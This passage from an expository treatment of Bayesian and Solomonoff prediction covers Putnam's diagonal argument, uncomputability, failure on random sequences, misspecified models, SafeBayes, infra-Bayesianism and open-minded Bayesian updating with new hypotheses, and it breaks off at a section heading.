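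The construction is easy to carry out by hand for Laplace's rule. Before any data, both symbols have probability 1/2, and we settle ties by choosing 0. The rule then assigns probability 1/3 to a 1, so the next symbol is 1. The counts are now equal, so both probabilities return to 1/2 and the next symbol is 0. The rule then assigns probability 2/5 to a 1, so the next symbol is 1. The result is 010101…, an easily recognized pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2.

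We could repair this failure by mixing Laplace's rule with the hypothesis "0 and 1 alternate". The repaired predictor is still computable, so there is another sequence that it predicts badly, and the same is true after every later repair.

The same argument shows why no program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. If one could, a mixture over its list with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would be computable. Putnam's construction would then produce a computable sequence on which this mixture never converges. But the hypothesis that predicts this sequence with certainty would be on the list, so the mixture would have to converge.

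### Why the predictor cannot predict a world that contains it

Levin's larger class seems to escape the diagonal argument, because the universal mixture belongs to it. But membership means only that a program can approximate the probabilities of whole strings from below. To predict the next symbol, the agent needs the ratio

ξ(1 | x) = ξ(x1) / ξ(x),

and a ratio of two rising estimates can move either way. Suppose that after some computing time the estimates are 0.008 for ξ(x1) and 0.010 for ξ(x), which gives a ratio of 0.8. The computer then discovers more programs that print x followed by a 0, and ξ(x) rises to 0.020. The ratio falls to 0.4. New programs that print x followed by a 1 might raise it to 0.6 later. The estimates do converge, but nobody can know when they are close, so the predictions are only limit-computable.

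Sterkenburg proves that the next-symbol probabilities can't be lower semicomputable. Suppose they were. A program could then print 1s until it confirmed that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the predictor's probability for 1 would converge to 1 on it. The program then prints a 0 and starts again. Its output is computable, but the predictor gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

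Suppose the world contains the predictor and responds to it. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) consider a world that outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, and they point out that one could do this to a real predictor. To settle ties, let this contrary world output 0 if the predictor gives 0 a probability of at most 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. If the contrary world were in the class, its weight would limit the total loss to a fixed number of bits. So the contrary world has no weight, and the predictor has no grain of truth.

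The class contains the universal mixture ξ but not the contrary world, because generating data from ξ is much easier than calculating ξ's predictions. To generate data, a program only has to feed random bits to a universal computer. The contrary world depends on whether a particular probability exceeds 1/2, which no computable process can determine in general. An opponent who reasons like the agent faces the same problem, because he must calculate predictions before choosing an action.

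One way to give the agent more computing power is to add a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops. The agent could then calculate the original mixture's predictions and so predict the original contrary world. But the stronger agent's world may contain other agents with halting oracles, and, as Fallenstein and colleagues observe, the oracle works only for programs that don't use it.

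If we enlarge the class to include programs that consult the halting oracle, the new mixture's predictions are only limit-computable relative to that oracle, and a new contrary world lies outside the enlarged class. Kusum states more generally that the gap returns for every oracle with fixed answers, and that a stronger oracle only moves it up a level. An oracle that may answer at random can end this regress, as a later section explains.

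### Random sequences on which it fails

Computable mixtures with a grain of truth are guaranteed to converge on Martin-Löf random sequences, as described in the previous section. Solomonoff's mixture isn't computable, and this guarantee doesn't extend to it.

Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal mixture and a sequence α, Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, on which the mixture's predictions do not converge to 1/2. They started from any universal mixture M and chose the symbols of α so that M never assigns the first n symbols of α a probability above 2^(−n), the fair coin's probability. By a theorem of Levin's, this bound makes α random. The output of the contrary world satisfies the same bound, so it also passes every computable test for a fair coin.

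The next step adds a misleading hypothesis, ν. If each infinite sequence is read as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, ν spreads its probability evenly over all fractions below α. When the next symbol of α is 0, any sequence that agrees with α so far and continues with a 1 lies above α, so ν excludes it. The hypothesis therefore predicts the 0 with certainty, although the right probability is 1/2. It is still lower semicomputable, because a program can approximate α by fractions that only increase.

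Hutter and Muchnik then mix the two, for instance with weight 8/9 on ν and 1/9 on M. The mixture still dominates everything M dominates, so it is universal. But wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, which happens at about a quarter of all steps, the mixture gives that 0 a probability of at least 2/3.

This left open whether a better choice of weights could avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that no choice can, since every universal mixture fails on some Martin-Löf random sequence. Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument from the fair coin to other computable distributions that satisfy a boundedness condition.

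A fair coin produces α with probability zero, so these failures don't affect the error bound. But they do mean that we can't choose among the universal mixtures by preferring one that converges on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik found a lower semicomputable predictor that does converge on all of them, but it is not universal. Under a stricter definition of randomness, 2-randomness, every universal mixture converges on every random sequence.

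### How universal the predictor is

Solomonoff called his theory a kind of "gold standard" for induction, and Hutter argues that it solves or eases many of the philosophical problems of Bayesian prediction. Sterkenburg accepts the theorems but doubts that they establish a universal method. He separates the claim that the predictor is reliable, meaning that it converges whenever the data come from a computable source, from the claim that it is optimal, meaning that it does about as well as any possible prediction method on any data.

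The reliability claim is true, but it gives no reason to prefer Levin's semimeasures. Solomonoff's first mixture, over the computable hypotheses alone, is equally reliable, and its probabilities always sum to 1. It is even further from computable, but this matters only if we require some degree of computability.

Whether the universal mixture is optimal depends on which prediction methods count as possible. If only computable predictors count, the mixture does nearly as well as each of them but isn't a possible method itself. If all limit-computable predictors count, the mixture is included, but Putnam's argument applies again, and no predictor in this class is optimal for the whole class. The mixture is optimal among the predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures, but Sterkenburg finds this an unnatural way to define the possible methods. He thinks it is as fair to conclude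 that the definition meets neither of Putnam's two demands as to call it the best compromise between them.

Sterkenburg is also sceptical about the link to simplicity. The proof of convergence needs only dominance, which any positive weights would provide. The preference for short programs affects the size of the bound for each world, but not whether the predictor converges.

Treating the mixture as an ideal for practical methods to approximate doesn't help much either. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of programming language and limit on computing time, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable predictor. Anyone who has to make a prediction must also stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and by Putnam's argument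 there is a computable world in which it never learns to predict.

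## A mixture whose hypotheses are all false

When no hypothesis on the list is true, the limit on the agent's excess log loss relative to each listed hypothesis still holds. But this only ensures that the agent predicts about as well as the best of its false hypotheses. Its predictions may converge to wrong values or never converge.

### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Suppose the agent from the first section, which starts with equal weight on a 1/3-coin and a 2/3-coin, watches a fair coin. After k ones and m zeros, the odds in favour of the 2/3-coin are 2^(k−m). The difference k − m is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability at each toss. With probability 1, it reaches every integer infinitely often. The agent therefore becomes 99.9% certain of the 2/3-coin, later 99.9% certain of the 1/3-coin, and so on forever. Its probability that the next toss is a 1 keeps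 moving between almost 2/3 and almost 1/3.

More data make false certainty more common, because the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses:

| Tosses | Average size of the lead | Runs in which one coin has a weight above 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 99.3% |

The agent is sure to swing eventually from near-certainty in one coin to near-certainty in the other, but the expected time this takes is infinite. In about 41% of long runs, the agent favors the same coin at least 90% of the time, so someone watching could easily think it had learned the real coin's bias.

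Before the first toss, the agent's prediction of 1/2 was exactly right, and it would have stayed right if the agent had never updated. Bayes's rule shifts weight to whichever coin better fits the tosses so far. Either coin alone has an expected excess log loss of ½ ln(9/8), or about 0.059 nats per toss, compared with the fair coin. Over 10,000 tosses, this adds up to 589 nats, while the mixture's excess loss is only slightly lower, at about 560 nats.

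The swings continue forever only if the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. If the true bias is 0.55, the lead of 1s over 0s grows by 0.1 per toss on average, and after 200 tosses the odds are typically about a million to one in favour of the 2/3-coin. The agent's probability for a 1 then converges to 2/3, which is 0.117 too high.

### Concentration on the nearest hypotheses

The 2/3-coin wins in this last case because it is closer to the truth in relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Let h(H) be the long-run average of hypothesis H's expected excess log loss per observation, relative to the true hypothesis. For a true bias of 0.55, h is 0.029 nats for the 2/3-coin and 0.099 nats for the 1/3-coin. For a fair coin, h is 0.059 nats for both.

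Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, for independent observations and under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended this to data that depend on the past in complicated ways. Apart from technical requirements, his conditions are:

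1. For each hypothesis H, the excess log loss per observation converges to h(H) with true probability 1. For independent tosses, this follows from the law of large numbers.
2. The prior doesn't put all its weight on hypotheses with infinite h.
3. Hypotheses whose averages converge slowly have very little prior weight. More precisely, there are growing sets of hypotheses, G₁, G₂, …, on each of which the averages converge uniformly. The prior weight outside Gₙ must shrink at least as fast as e^(−βn), with β more than twice the lowest divergence rate available. The convergence on Gₙ must also be nearly complete by time n, and the sets must eventually include hypotheses about as good as the best ones, both overall and within any group of hypotheses that we want to compare.

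Let h* be the lowest rate available. Under these conditions, the posterior weight of a hypothesis with rate h shrinks roughly like e^(−(h − h*)t), and any group of hypotheses whose lowest rate is above h* loses all its weight in the limit. The theorem doesn't determine how the agent divides its weight among hypotheses with the same rate, so the swings between the two coins are consistent with it.

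The third condition is necessary because, whatever the data, a long list can contain a hypothesis that fits them by luck. Shalizi's example is a hypothesis that puts probability 1 on endless repetitions of the data seen so far. It fits perfectly until the pattern breaks, but by then another hypothesis of the same kind fits the longer record. If such hypotheses have enough prior weight, one of them always dominates the posterior, although each soon fails. For a finite list of coins with biases strictly between 0 and 1, this problem can't arise and all the conditions hold.

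Shalizi also gives a bound on the error that remains. For observations of 0s and 1s, it implies that the error in the agent's probability for the next symbol eventually stays below any number greater than √h*. In the two-coin example, √h* is about 0.24, while the actual error approaches 1/6 at its worst.

### Low log loss and bad decisions

The hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy may be a poor guide to action. Suppose the true coin gives a 1 with probability 0.05, and the agent considers only two hypotheses, under which that probability is 0.001 or 0.15. The 0.15 hypothesis has the lower excess loss, 0.051 nats per toss against 0.148, because the 0.001 hypothesis incurs a large loss on every 1. The posterior therefore concentrates on 0.15. If a ticket costs 0.10 and pays 1 when the next toss is a 1, the agent buys it and loses 0.05 on average, whereas an agent that believed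 the 0.001 hypothesis would decline it.

More surprisingly, the posterior can fail to settle on the nearest hypothesis even when that hypothesis would lead to the best decisions. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed such a case for an agent that must predict a label, 0 or 1, from a list of features. The agent considers classifiers c₀, c₁, c₂, …, each of which outputs the value of one feature. To get probabilities from a classifier, the agent assumes that its output is wrong with some fixed probability θ, regardless of the features. The agent has a prior over θ as well as over the classifiers.

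In one version of the design, the good classifier c₀ misclassifies 20% of examples. Every other classifier is right on the 40% of examples that are easy. On the remaining 60%, each of these classifiers is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the rest, so each misclassifies 30% of all examples. The hypothesis based on c₀ with θ = 0.2 is the nearest to the truth, but it is still false because it ignores the information that the other features carry about the label.

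After 1,000 examples, about 600 have been hard. A given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2^(−600), so among roughly the first 2^600 bad classifiers there is probably one with a perfect record. The prior weights fall slowly, roughly as 1/k for the kth classifier, so this lucky classifier starts with a weight of around 2^(−600). The good classifier has a log loss of about 722 bits, because its 20% error rate adds 0.722 bits per example. The lucky classifier is therefore ahead by about 120 bits, even after accounting for its small prior weight. It will soon make a mistake, but by then there will be another lucky classifier further down the list.

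Grünwald and Langford prove that this continues for any amount of data, with probability approaching 1. The largest gap their construction allows is between an achievable error rate of 0.20 and an actual rate of almost 0.36. The result holds for any prior weight below 1 on the good classifier. If that classifier's hypothesis were true, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem would guarantee convergence even with a tiny prior weight.

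A method that penalizes low prior weight more heavily avoids this problem. Grünwald and Langford add √((ln(1/w) + ln m)/(2m)) to each classifier's observed error rate, where w is the classifier's prior weight and m is the number of examples, and choose the classifier with the lowest total. After 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier's total is about 0.46, while the good classifier's is about 0.26 if its prior weight is 1/2.

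The posterior does settle on the nearest hypothesis if the set of classifiers is simple enough (for example, finite) or if the set of distributions is convex, i.e. contains every average of its members. But enlarging the set to include all averages doesn't solve the agent's problem, because the distribution in the larger set that is nearest to the truth may classify worse than c₀.

### The same failure in ordinary regression

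The classification example is artificial. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) looks for the same failure in a standard statistical task. In its simplest experiment, an agent fits a curve to pairs of numbers (X, Y). For about half the points, X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y is pure noise around 0. The other half lie exactly at (0, 0). The agent considers polynomials of degree up to 50, including the best curve, the flat line Y = 0. The agent's only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

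After 100 data points, the agent's average curve fits the noise and predicts badly, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the agent only on the points that satisfied its assumptions, it did very well.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), an earlier and longer version of the paper, describes the main experiments in more detail. In these experiments, the agent chooses among models with up to 50 or up to 100 input variables, of which only the first four matter. When all points have a noise variance of 1/40, Bayesian averaging works very well, and the additional variables do no harm. When half the points are exactly zero and the rest have a noise variance of 1/20, which leaves the overall variance unchanged, the agent gives most of its weight to models with far too many variables and is overconfident about its accuracy. It eventually recovers,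 but needs much more data with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, though they don't prove it.

The agent's log loss is low throughout, even lower than that of the best single hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression". For example, an equally weighted average of the two coins predicts a fair coin with exactly the right probabilities. Its expected log loss is 0.693 nats per toss, compared with 0.752 for each coin alone. In the regression example, many wrong curves agree at X = 0 and differ elsewhere, so their combined prediction is narrow at 0 and wide everywhere else. This matches the real noise better than any single hypothesis can. The log loss therefore favours a spread of bad curves over the one good line, although the average of those curves is a worse estimate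 of Y.

### Slower learning as a repair

The proposed repair is to make the data count for less. With a learning rate η between 0 and 1, the agent's new weights are proportional to

wᵢ · Hᵢ(x)^η.

At η = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and at η = 0 the agent never learns. In the two-coin example, with η = 0.4, a lead of ten moves the odds to 16 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. The smaller η slows the swings but can't stop them, because the lead still eventually exceeds any fixed number.

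A lower learning rate does help when there is a unique nearest hypothesis B that the posterior fails to find. In *The Safe Bayesian*, Grünwald explains why with the ratio H(z)/B(z) for a single observation z. Standard convergence proofs rely on the expected value of this ratio being at most 1 for every hypothesis H, which holds if B is true but can fail if B is false. The critical learning rate is the largest η, up to 1, at which the expected value of (H(z)/B(z))^η is at most 1 for every H. The proofs work again at learning rates below this value.

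For the classifiers with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the expected value at η = 1 is 1.4 when H is the hypothesis that some bad classifier never errs. The expected value is at most 1 for every bad classifier and every θ only when η is below about 0.39.

The agent doesn't know the true distribution, so it has to estimate a good rate from the data. Treating η as another unknown and applying Bayes's rule to it doesn't work, because this again rewards low log loss and tends to select a rate close to 1. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tries the rates 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then selects the rate with the lowest total. A posterior spread over bad hypotheses scores badly because a random draw doesn't benefit from averaging their predictions. With the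 two coins at equal weights, for example, a random draw has an expected loss of 0.752 nats, while the averaged prediction has an expected loss of 0.693 nats.

Grünwald proves that SafeBayes learns to predict as well as the best single hypothesis if the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses near the best one and no two hypotheses differ by more than a fixed factor in the probability they give any observation. The guarantee applies to the average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. In the first regression example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the larger experiments, it needed about twice as many points as in the runs without false assumptions, as we would expect when half the points carry little information. But in the supplementary material to the 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that the method doesn't help with some false models.

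The learning rate also matters less than these examples might suggest. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that once the posterior has concentrated, changing the rate has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) concludes that predictive performance then doesn't indicate which rate to choose. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that, for the standard Gaussian linear model, one recently proposed test, which compares the data with the model's own predictions, can't distinguish between rates at any sample size. These findings are compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's results, because the harm in their experiments occurs while the posterior is still spread over many bad hypotheses.

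### Success without a grain of truth

A list of false hypotheses can also be good enough for prediction. Suppose that for every ε > 0, the list contains a hypothesis whose expected excess log loss over the truth is at most ε per observation in the long run. If this hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture's average excess after t observations is at most about ε + ln(1/w)/t. The second term vanishes as t grows, and since ε can be as small as we like, the average excess tends to 0. By Pinsker's inequality, the average squared error also tends to 0, so large errors become increasingly rare. Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky studied this kind of convergence in the 1990s under the name "almost weak merging". They showed that it occurs if the prior is spread closely enough around the truth, even if the truth itself has no weight.

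In Shalizi's main example, a process produces 0s and 1s, with the 1s in blocks of even length. After an odd number of 1s since the last 0, the next symbol must be a 1. Otherwise it is a fair toss. The agent considers only Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding symbols and every probability is strictly between 0 and 1. All of these chains are false, because a block of 1s can be longer than any fixed memory. But the last ten symbols are insufficient to determine the probabilities for the next one only when all ten are 1s, which happens about 3% of the time. With twenty symbols, this falls to 0.1%.

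The infimum of the divergence rates is therefore 0, although no hypothesis on the list attains it. The posterior shifts to chains with longer and longer memories without settling on any of them. With a suitable prior, the agent's probabilities for the next symbol converge to the true ones. Strong merging still fails, because every chain on the list, and therefore the agent, assigns probability 1 to a block of odd length eventually appearing. The true process never produces one after its first 0.

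More generally, a mixture over all finite-memory processes predicts every stationary process (one whose probabilities don't change over time), as Ryabko (2016) notes in *Things Bayes can't do*.

### What mixtures can and cannot achieve

The set of possible truths may also be so large that no predictor's average excess loss tends to 0 on all of them. We can then ask how small the long-run average excess loss can be in the worst case. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, proves that for any set of hypotheses, even an uncountable one without any structure, some mixture of countably many members attains this minimum if the truth is in the set. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (2010) describes a similar earlier result that if a good predictor for a set exists, we can build one by mixing countably many of the set's members.

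In one of Ryabko's examples, the set contains every deterministic sequence in which the share of 1s tends to 1/3. The 1/3-coin has a log loss of 0.918 bits per symbol on these sequences, and no predictor has a better worst case. A mixture of countably many deterministic hypotheses can match this loss. Only about 2^(0.918n) strings of length n have roughly the right share of 1s. For each of these strings, we list one sequence that begins with it, and we divide the weight for that length equally among the listed sequences. We repeat this for longer and longer strings. Most sequences in the set are never listed, but at every stage some listed sequence matches the true sequence so far. Its weight is about 2^(−0.918n), so the mixture has the same loss per symbol as the coin.

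If the truth may lie outside the set, we can only ask the agent to do as well as the best hypothesis in the set. If the set is countable, a mixture with any positive weights does this on average, because its excess loss relative to each hypothesis is bounded. For uncountable sets, Ryabko shows that every mixture can fail to do this even when another predictor succeeds.

His counterexample uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2. The set contains one hypothesis for each sequence of 0s and 1s that is typical of the 1/3-coin. Each hypothesis gives the same probabilities as the 1/3-coin while the data match its sequence, and predicts 2s forever after the first mismatch. If the data follow one of these sequences, the matching hypothesis has a loss of 0.918 bits per symbol, as does a simple predictor based on the 1/3-coin. A mixture, however, has to divide its prior weight among all the sequences, which adds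 another 0.918 bits per symbol on average. Its total loss of 1.84 bits per symbol is higher than the 1.58 bits from guessing at random among the three symbols.

Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a set of hypotheses large enough to contain the truth, even if this makes some error unavoidable. If we don't know how part of a process behaves, we can allow it to be any sequence and model it as fair coin tosses, which minimizes the worst-case log loss.

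### Sets of distributions as hypotheses

Modeling symbols as fair tosses is safe for log loss but not for every decision. In a sequence like Kusum's from the previous section, every even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it and the rest follow no known rule. Suppose someone sells tickets that cost 1 unit and pay 3 if the next odd-numbered symbol is a 1. An agent that models the odd-numbered symbols as fair tosses expects to gain 0.5 per ticket, so it buys. If the seller controls the symbols and always chooses 0, the agent loses 1 unit on every ticket.

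Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for worlds that an agent can only partly describe. In its basic form, a hypothesis is a convex set of distributions instead of a single one. In the example, the set contains every distribution in which even-numbered symbols repeat their predecessors. The agent judges a strategy by its lowest expected payoff over the set, and if it has several such hypotheses, it averages these worst cases using its prior weights. It refuses the ticket above because some distribution in the set makes the ticket worthless. But it buys a ticket on the same terms that pays out when an even-numbered symbol repeats its predecessor, and is certain to gain 2.

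If the true distribution belongs to one of the agent's sets, the agent is guaranteed a long-run payoff at least about as high as the best that any single strategy can guarantee across every distribution in that set. This holds only if the agent can learn which set applies without making irreversible mistakes. The agent still needs a grain of truth, but only in the sense that one of its partial descriptions of the world must be true.

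In return, the agent gives up gains it can't be sure of. If the odd-numbered symbols really are fair tosses, it forgoes an average of 0.5 units on every ticket it refuses. Updating is also more complicated. If the agent applied Bayes's rule to each distribution in a set, the worst case could change after an observation, and the agent might abandon a plan it had correctly judged best at the start. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by tracking what the agent would have received if the observations had been different, which makes the agent's beliefs depend on its payoffs. The choice of sets also matters. The set of all distributions always contains the truth, but it guarantees only what the agent could secure without knowing anything about the world.

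## An agent that adds new hypotheses while it learns

An agent whose hypotheses are all false could do better by adding the true one. Bayes's rule only rescales existing weights, so the agent needs a second rule to give new hypotheses weight. Under the obvious rules, an endless supply of false hypotheses can keep the agent's predictions wrong even after it has added the true one. The agent avoids this if new hypotheses draw their weight from a limited reserve and gain no weight from data that arrived before they were added.

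### The problem of new theories

Scientists often think of a theory only after seeing the data it explains. A standard Bayesian agent can't do this, and philosophers call this limitation the problem of new theories. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that updating alone can't supply new hypotheses, although a larger Bayesian framework may allow them.

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists should compare only hypotheses that someone has seriously put forward, and add new ones as they arrive. Sterkenburg and de Heide recount that Shimony traced this idea to Putnam's 1963 paper *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic*, which contains Putnam's diagonal argument.

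Shimony's central principle, the "tempering condition", requires every seriously proposed hypothesis to have a prior high enough to give it a chance of being accepted. His critic Paul Teller objected that "seriously proposed" was too vague. In *Vindication*, Shimony replied that a proposal is serious if it comes from circumstances that have produced good hypotheses before, and that this standard can change as scientific method improves.

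Shimony also discussed a catch-all, a reserve of prior probability for all hypotheses that nobody has formulated yet. When the agent adds a new hypothesis, it takes that hypothesis's prior from the catch-all. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off".

### Three rules for a new hypothesis

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, turned these ideas into exact rules for what they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses, a careful kitchen where each dish has a 1% chance of infection and a careless one where the chance is 20%. All five tests come out positive. This result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so with equal priors she becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the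 result is very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, and she now thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and every test therefore comes out positive.

Under the *vocal* rule, every calculation includes the catch-all. Its prior, τ, and the probability it gives the data are symbols without numerical values. To add a new hypothesis, the agent gives it a prior p, reduces the catch-all's prior to τ − p, and applies Bayes's rule to all the data so far. The agent can't calculate any posterior weight because of the unknown symbols, but they cancel out of the ratio between the weights of two explicit hypotheses. If the inspector gives her three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

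The *silent* rule leaves the catch-all out. All weights are conditional on the truth being on the current list, so they sum to 1. When the agent adds a new hypothesis, it chooses that hypothesis's posterior weight p directly and multiplies every other weight by 1 − p. The inspector could give the hypothesis of contaminated strips a weight of 0.01 or 0.99. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that this allows too much freedom, because the five positive tests need not influence her choice.

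They therefore recommend a *hybrid* rule. The agent ignores the catch-all until a new hypothesis H arrives. It then takes a prior p for H from the catch-all and calculates what the weights would be if H had been on the list from the start. If x is the data so far and ξ(x) is the probability that the mixture over the old list gives to x, the posterior weight of H is

p · H(x) / (p · H(x) + (1 − τ) · ξ(x)).

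The old hypotheses share the remaining weight in the same proportions as before. Suppose the catch-all starts with half of the inspector's prior, and she takes 0.01 from it for the hypothesis of contaminated strips. Then ξ(x) is 0.00016, and the old data raise the new hypothesis's weight from 0.01 to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00008), or 0.992.

Wenmackers and Romeijn don't give τ a definite value even here, but Sterkenburg and de Heide do, because a reserve of unspecified size can't limit how much the agent takes out of it.

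### A stream of false newcomers

Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether an open-minded agent converges once the true hypothesis is on its list. It does if only finitely many hypotheses are added afterwards, because after the last addition it is an ordinary Bayesian agent with a grain of truth, and so it merges strongly. But nobody knows when the true hypothesis has been found, so nobody can say when to stop adding hypotheses. They therefore consider an agent that has to accept new hypotheses forever, whether or not it needs them.

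The silent rule fails immediately. Suppose the truth is a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.9, and the agent has this hypothesis on its list. Someone repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis that the next symbol will certainly be a 0, and the agent gives each one a posterior weight of 0.11. Even if the true hypothesis has all the remaining weight, the agent's probability for a 0 is 0.11 + 0.89 · 0.1, or about 0.20, twice the true value. The next 1 refutes the new hypothesis, but someone soon proposes another.

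Sterkenburg and de Heide keep the weight of the new hypotheses above a tenth by some fixed margin so that the agent's probability for a 0 is too high whatever the other hypotheses predict. If the other hypotheses predict correctly, giving the new ones any fixed share of the weight is enough to prevent convergence.

Requiring the agent to choose a prior for each new hypothesis and calculate the posterior from the old data adds no safety without a limit on the priors. The agent can still reach any posterior weight by choosing a suitable prior (unless the hypothesis gave the data probability 0). Using the old data may even make things worse, because people propose hypotheses after seeing the data. A new hypothesis may therefore overfit, fitting the past very well but predicting badly from then on.

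Suppose nine of the first ten tosses were 1s. The true coin gives this sequence a probability of 0.9⁹ · 0.1, or 0.039. A hypothesis tailored to the sequence can give it a probability of 1, which is 26 times as much. With a prior of 1/200, the tailored hypothesis gets a posterior weight of 0.115, again more than a tenth. Its advantage grows exponentially with the amount of data. After 50 typical tosses, a prior of about one in a hundred million is enough for a posterior weight of a tenth.

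### Shrinking priors do not stop them

Under the hybrid rule, the newcomers' priors together can't exceed the catch-all's probability, so if infinitely many newcomers arrive, their priors must shrink towards 0. Earman feared that later theories would therefore start with too little probability to have a chance. Sterkenburg and de Heide found the opposite danger, that false newcomers still end up with too much probability.

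Suppose a fair coin generates the data. The fair-coin hypothesis is the only one on the list at first and has a prior of 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for the catch-all. The hypotheses added later have priors of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Each of them assigns probability 1 to all the data up to the point when it is added, assigns probability 0.9 to the next symbol being a 1, and treats every symbol after that as a fair coin flip.

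A newcomer with a tiny prior needs a large advantage on past data, which it gets if the agent waits long enough before adding it. Each toss halves the probability that the older hypotheses give to the data, while the next newcomer fits every toss perfectly. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the wait is long enough if newcomer i arrives more than 1 + i + log₂(1/τ) tosses after the previous one, where τ is the catch-all's prior just after the truth joined the list. Here τ is 1/2, so i + 3 tosses are enough. The table assumes that each newcomer correctly predicts a 1, which makes it harder for the next newcomer to overtake the previous one.

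| Newcomer | Tosses so far | Newcomer's prior | Newcomer's posterior | Fair coin's posterior | Agent's probability for a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 9 | 1/8 | 0.89 | 0.007 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 15 | 1/16 | 0.94 | 0.0002 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 22 | 1/32 | 0.97 | 0.000004 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 30 | 1/64 | 0.99 | 0.00000003 | 0.89 |

Between additions, every hypothesis on the list behaves like a fair coin, so the agent predicts correctly. But each addition causes another error of more than 0.35, and these errors never stop. This happens on every possible sequence of tosses. The waits between additions don't have to grow in this example. If a hypothesis were added after every fifth toss, a fifth of the agent's predictions would be off by more than 0.35.

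### Why the truth's fixed prior is not enough

Throughout this example, the fair coin keeps its prior of 1/2. At every moment, the mixture over the current list, recomputed from the start, gives each sequence at least half of its true probability. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, such a mixture merges strongly with the truth, but the agent's predictions don't converge.

The reason is that the agent never used this mixture to predict the data that produced it. After the fifth newcomer arrives, the mixture over the new list gives the thirty tosses in the table a probability of about 0.016, almost entirely because the fifth newcomer fits them perfectly, but it wasn't on the list when the agent made its predictions. The product of the probabilities the agent actually gave to the thirty tosses is about one in a hundred million.

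Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds for the mixture over any one list of hypotheses. It guarantees convergence on almost every sequence the coin could produce. But people devised the new hypotheses to fit one particular sequence, which had probability 0 in advance and so can be among the exceptions. Different data would have prompted different new hypotheses, and so a different mixture.

To find out whether the agent converges, we therefore have to look at the predictions it makes as it goes along. Sterkenburg and de Heide suppose that there is a fixed scheme, unknown to the agent, that determines which hypotheses are on the list after each finite sequence and what weights they have. The agent's probability for the next symbol is then settled after every possible sequence. Multiplying these probabilities gives the *completed agent measure*:

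P(x₁…xₜ) = (agent's probability for x₁) · (its probability for x₂ after x₁) · … · (its probability for xₜ after x₁…xₜ₋₁),

where each factor uses only the hypotheses on the list at that time. P is a single distribution over sequences, so we can ask whether it dominates the truth.

In the fair-coin example, no constant c works for all sequences. Whenever a 0 follows an arrival, the agent has given it a probability of less than 0.15 instead of 1/2, so the ratio of P to the true probability falls by a factor of more than three. If this happens after every arrival, the ratio tends to 0. The agent's expected log loss also exceeds the fair coin's by an amount that grows without limit, because each newcomer adds between 0.35 and 0.51 nats. In an ordinary mixture, a prior of 1/2 on the fair coin would keep this excess below 0.69 nats.

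Even if a guarantee holds for every scheme, the exceptional sequences on which it fails may depend on the scheme, just as they depend on the prior for an ordinary Bayesian agent. Sterkenburg and de Heide admit some tension between a fixed scheme and the original motivation that nobody knows in advance which ideas will come up. But they doubt that proving a result for an arbitrary scheme commits anyone to the view that future discoveries are already settled.

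### Two repairs

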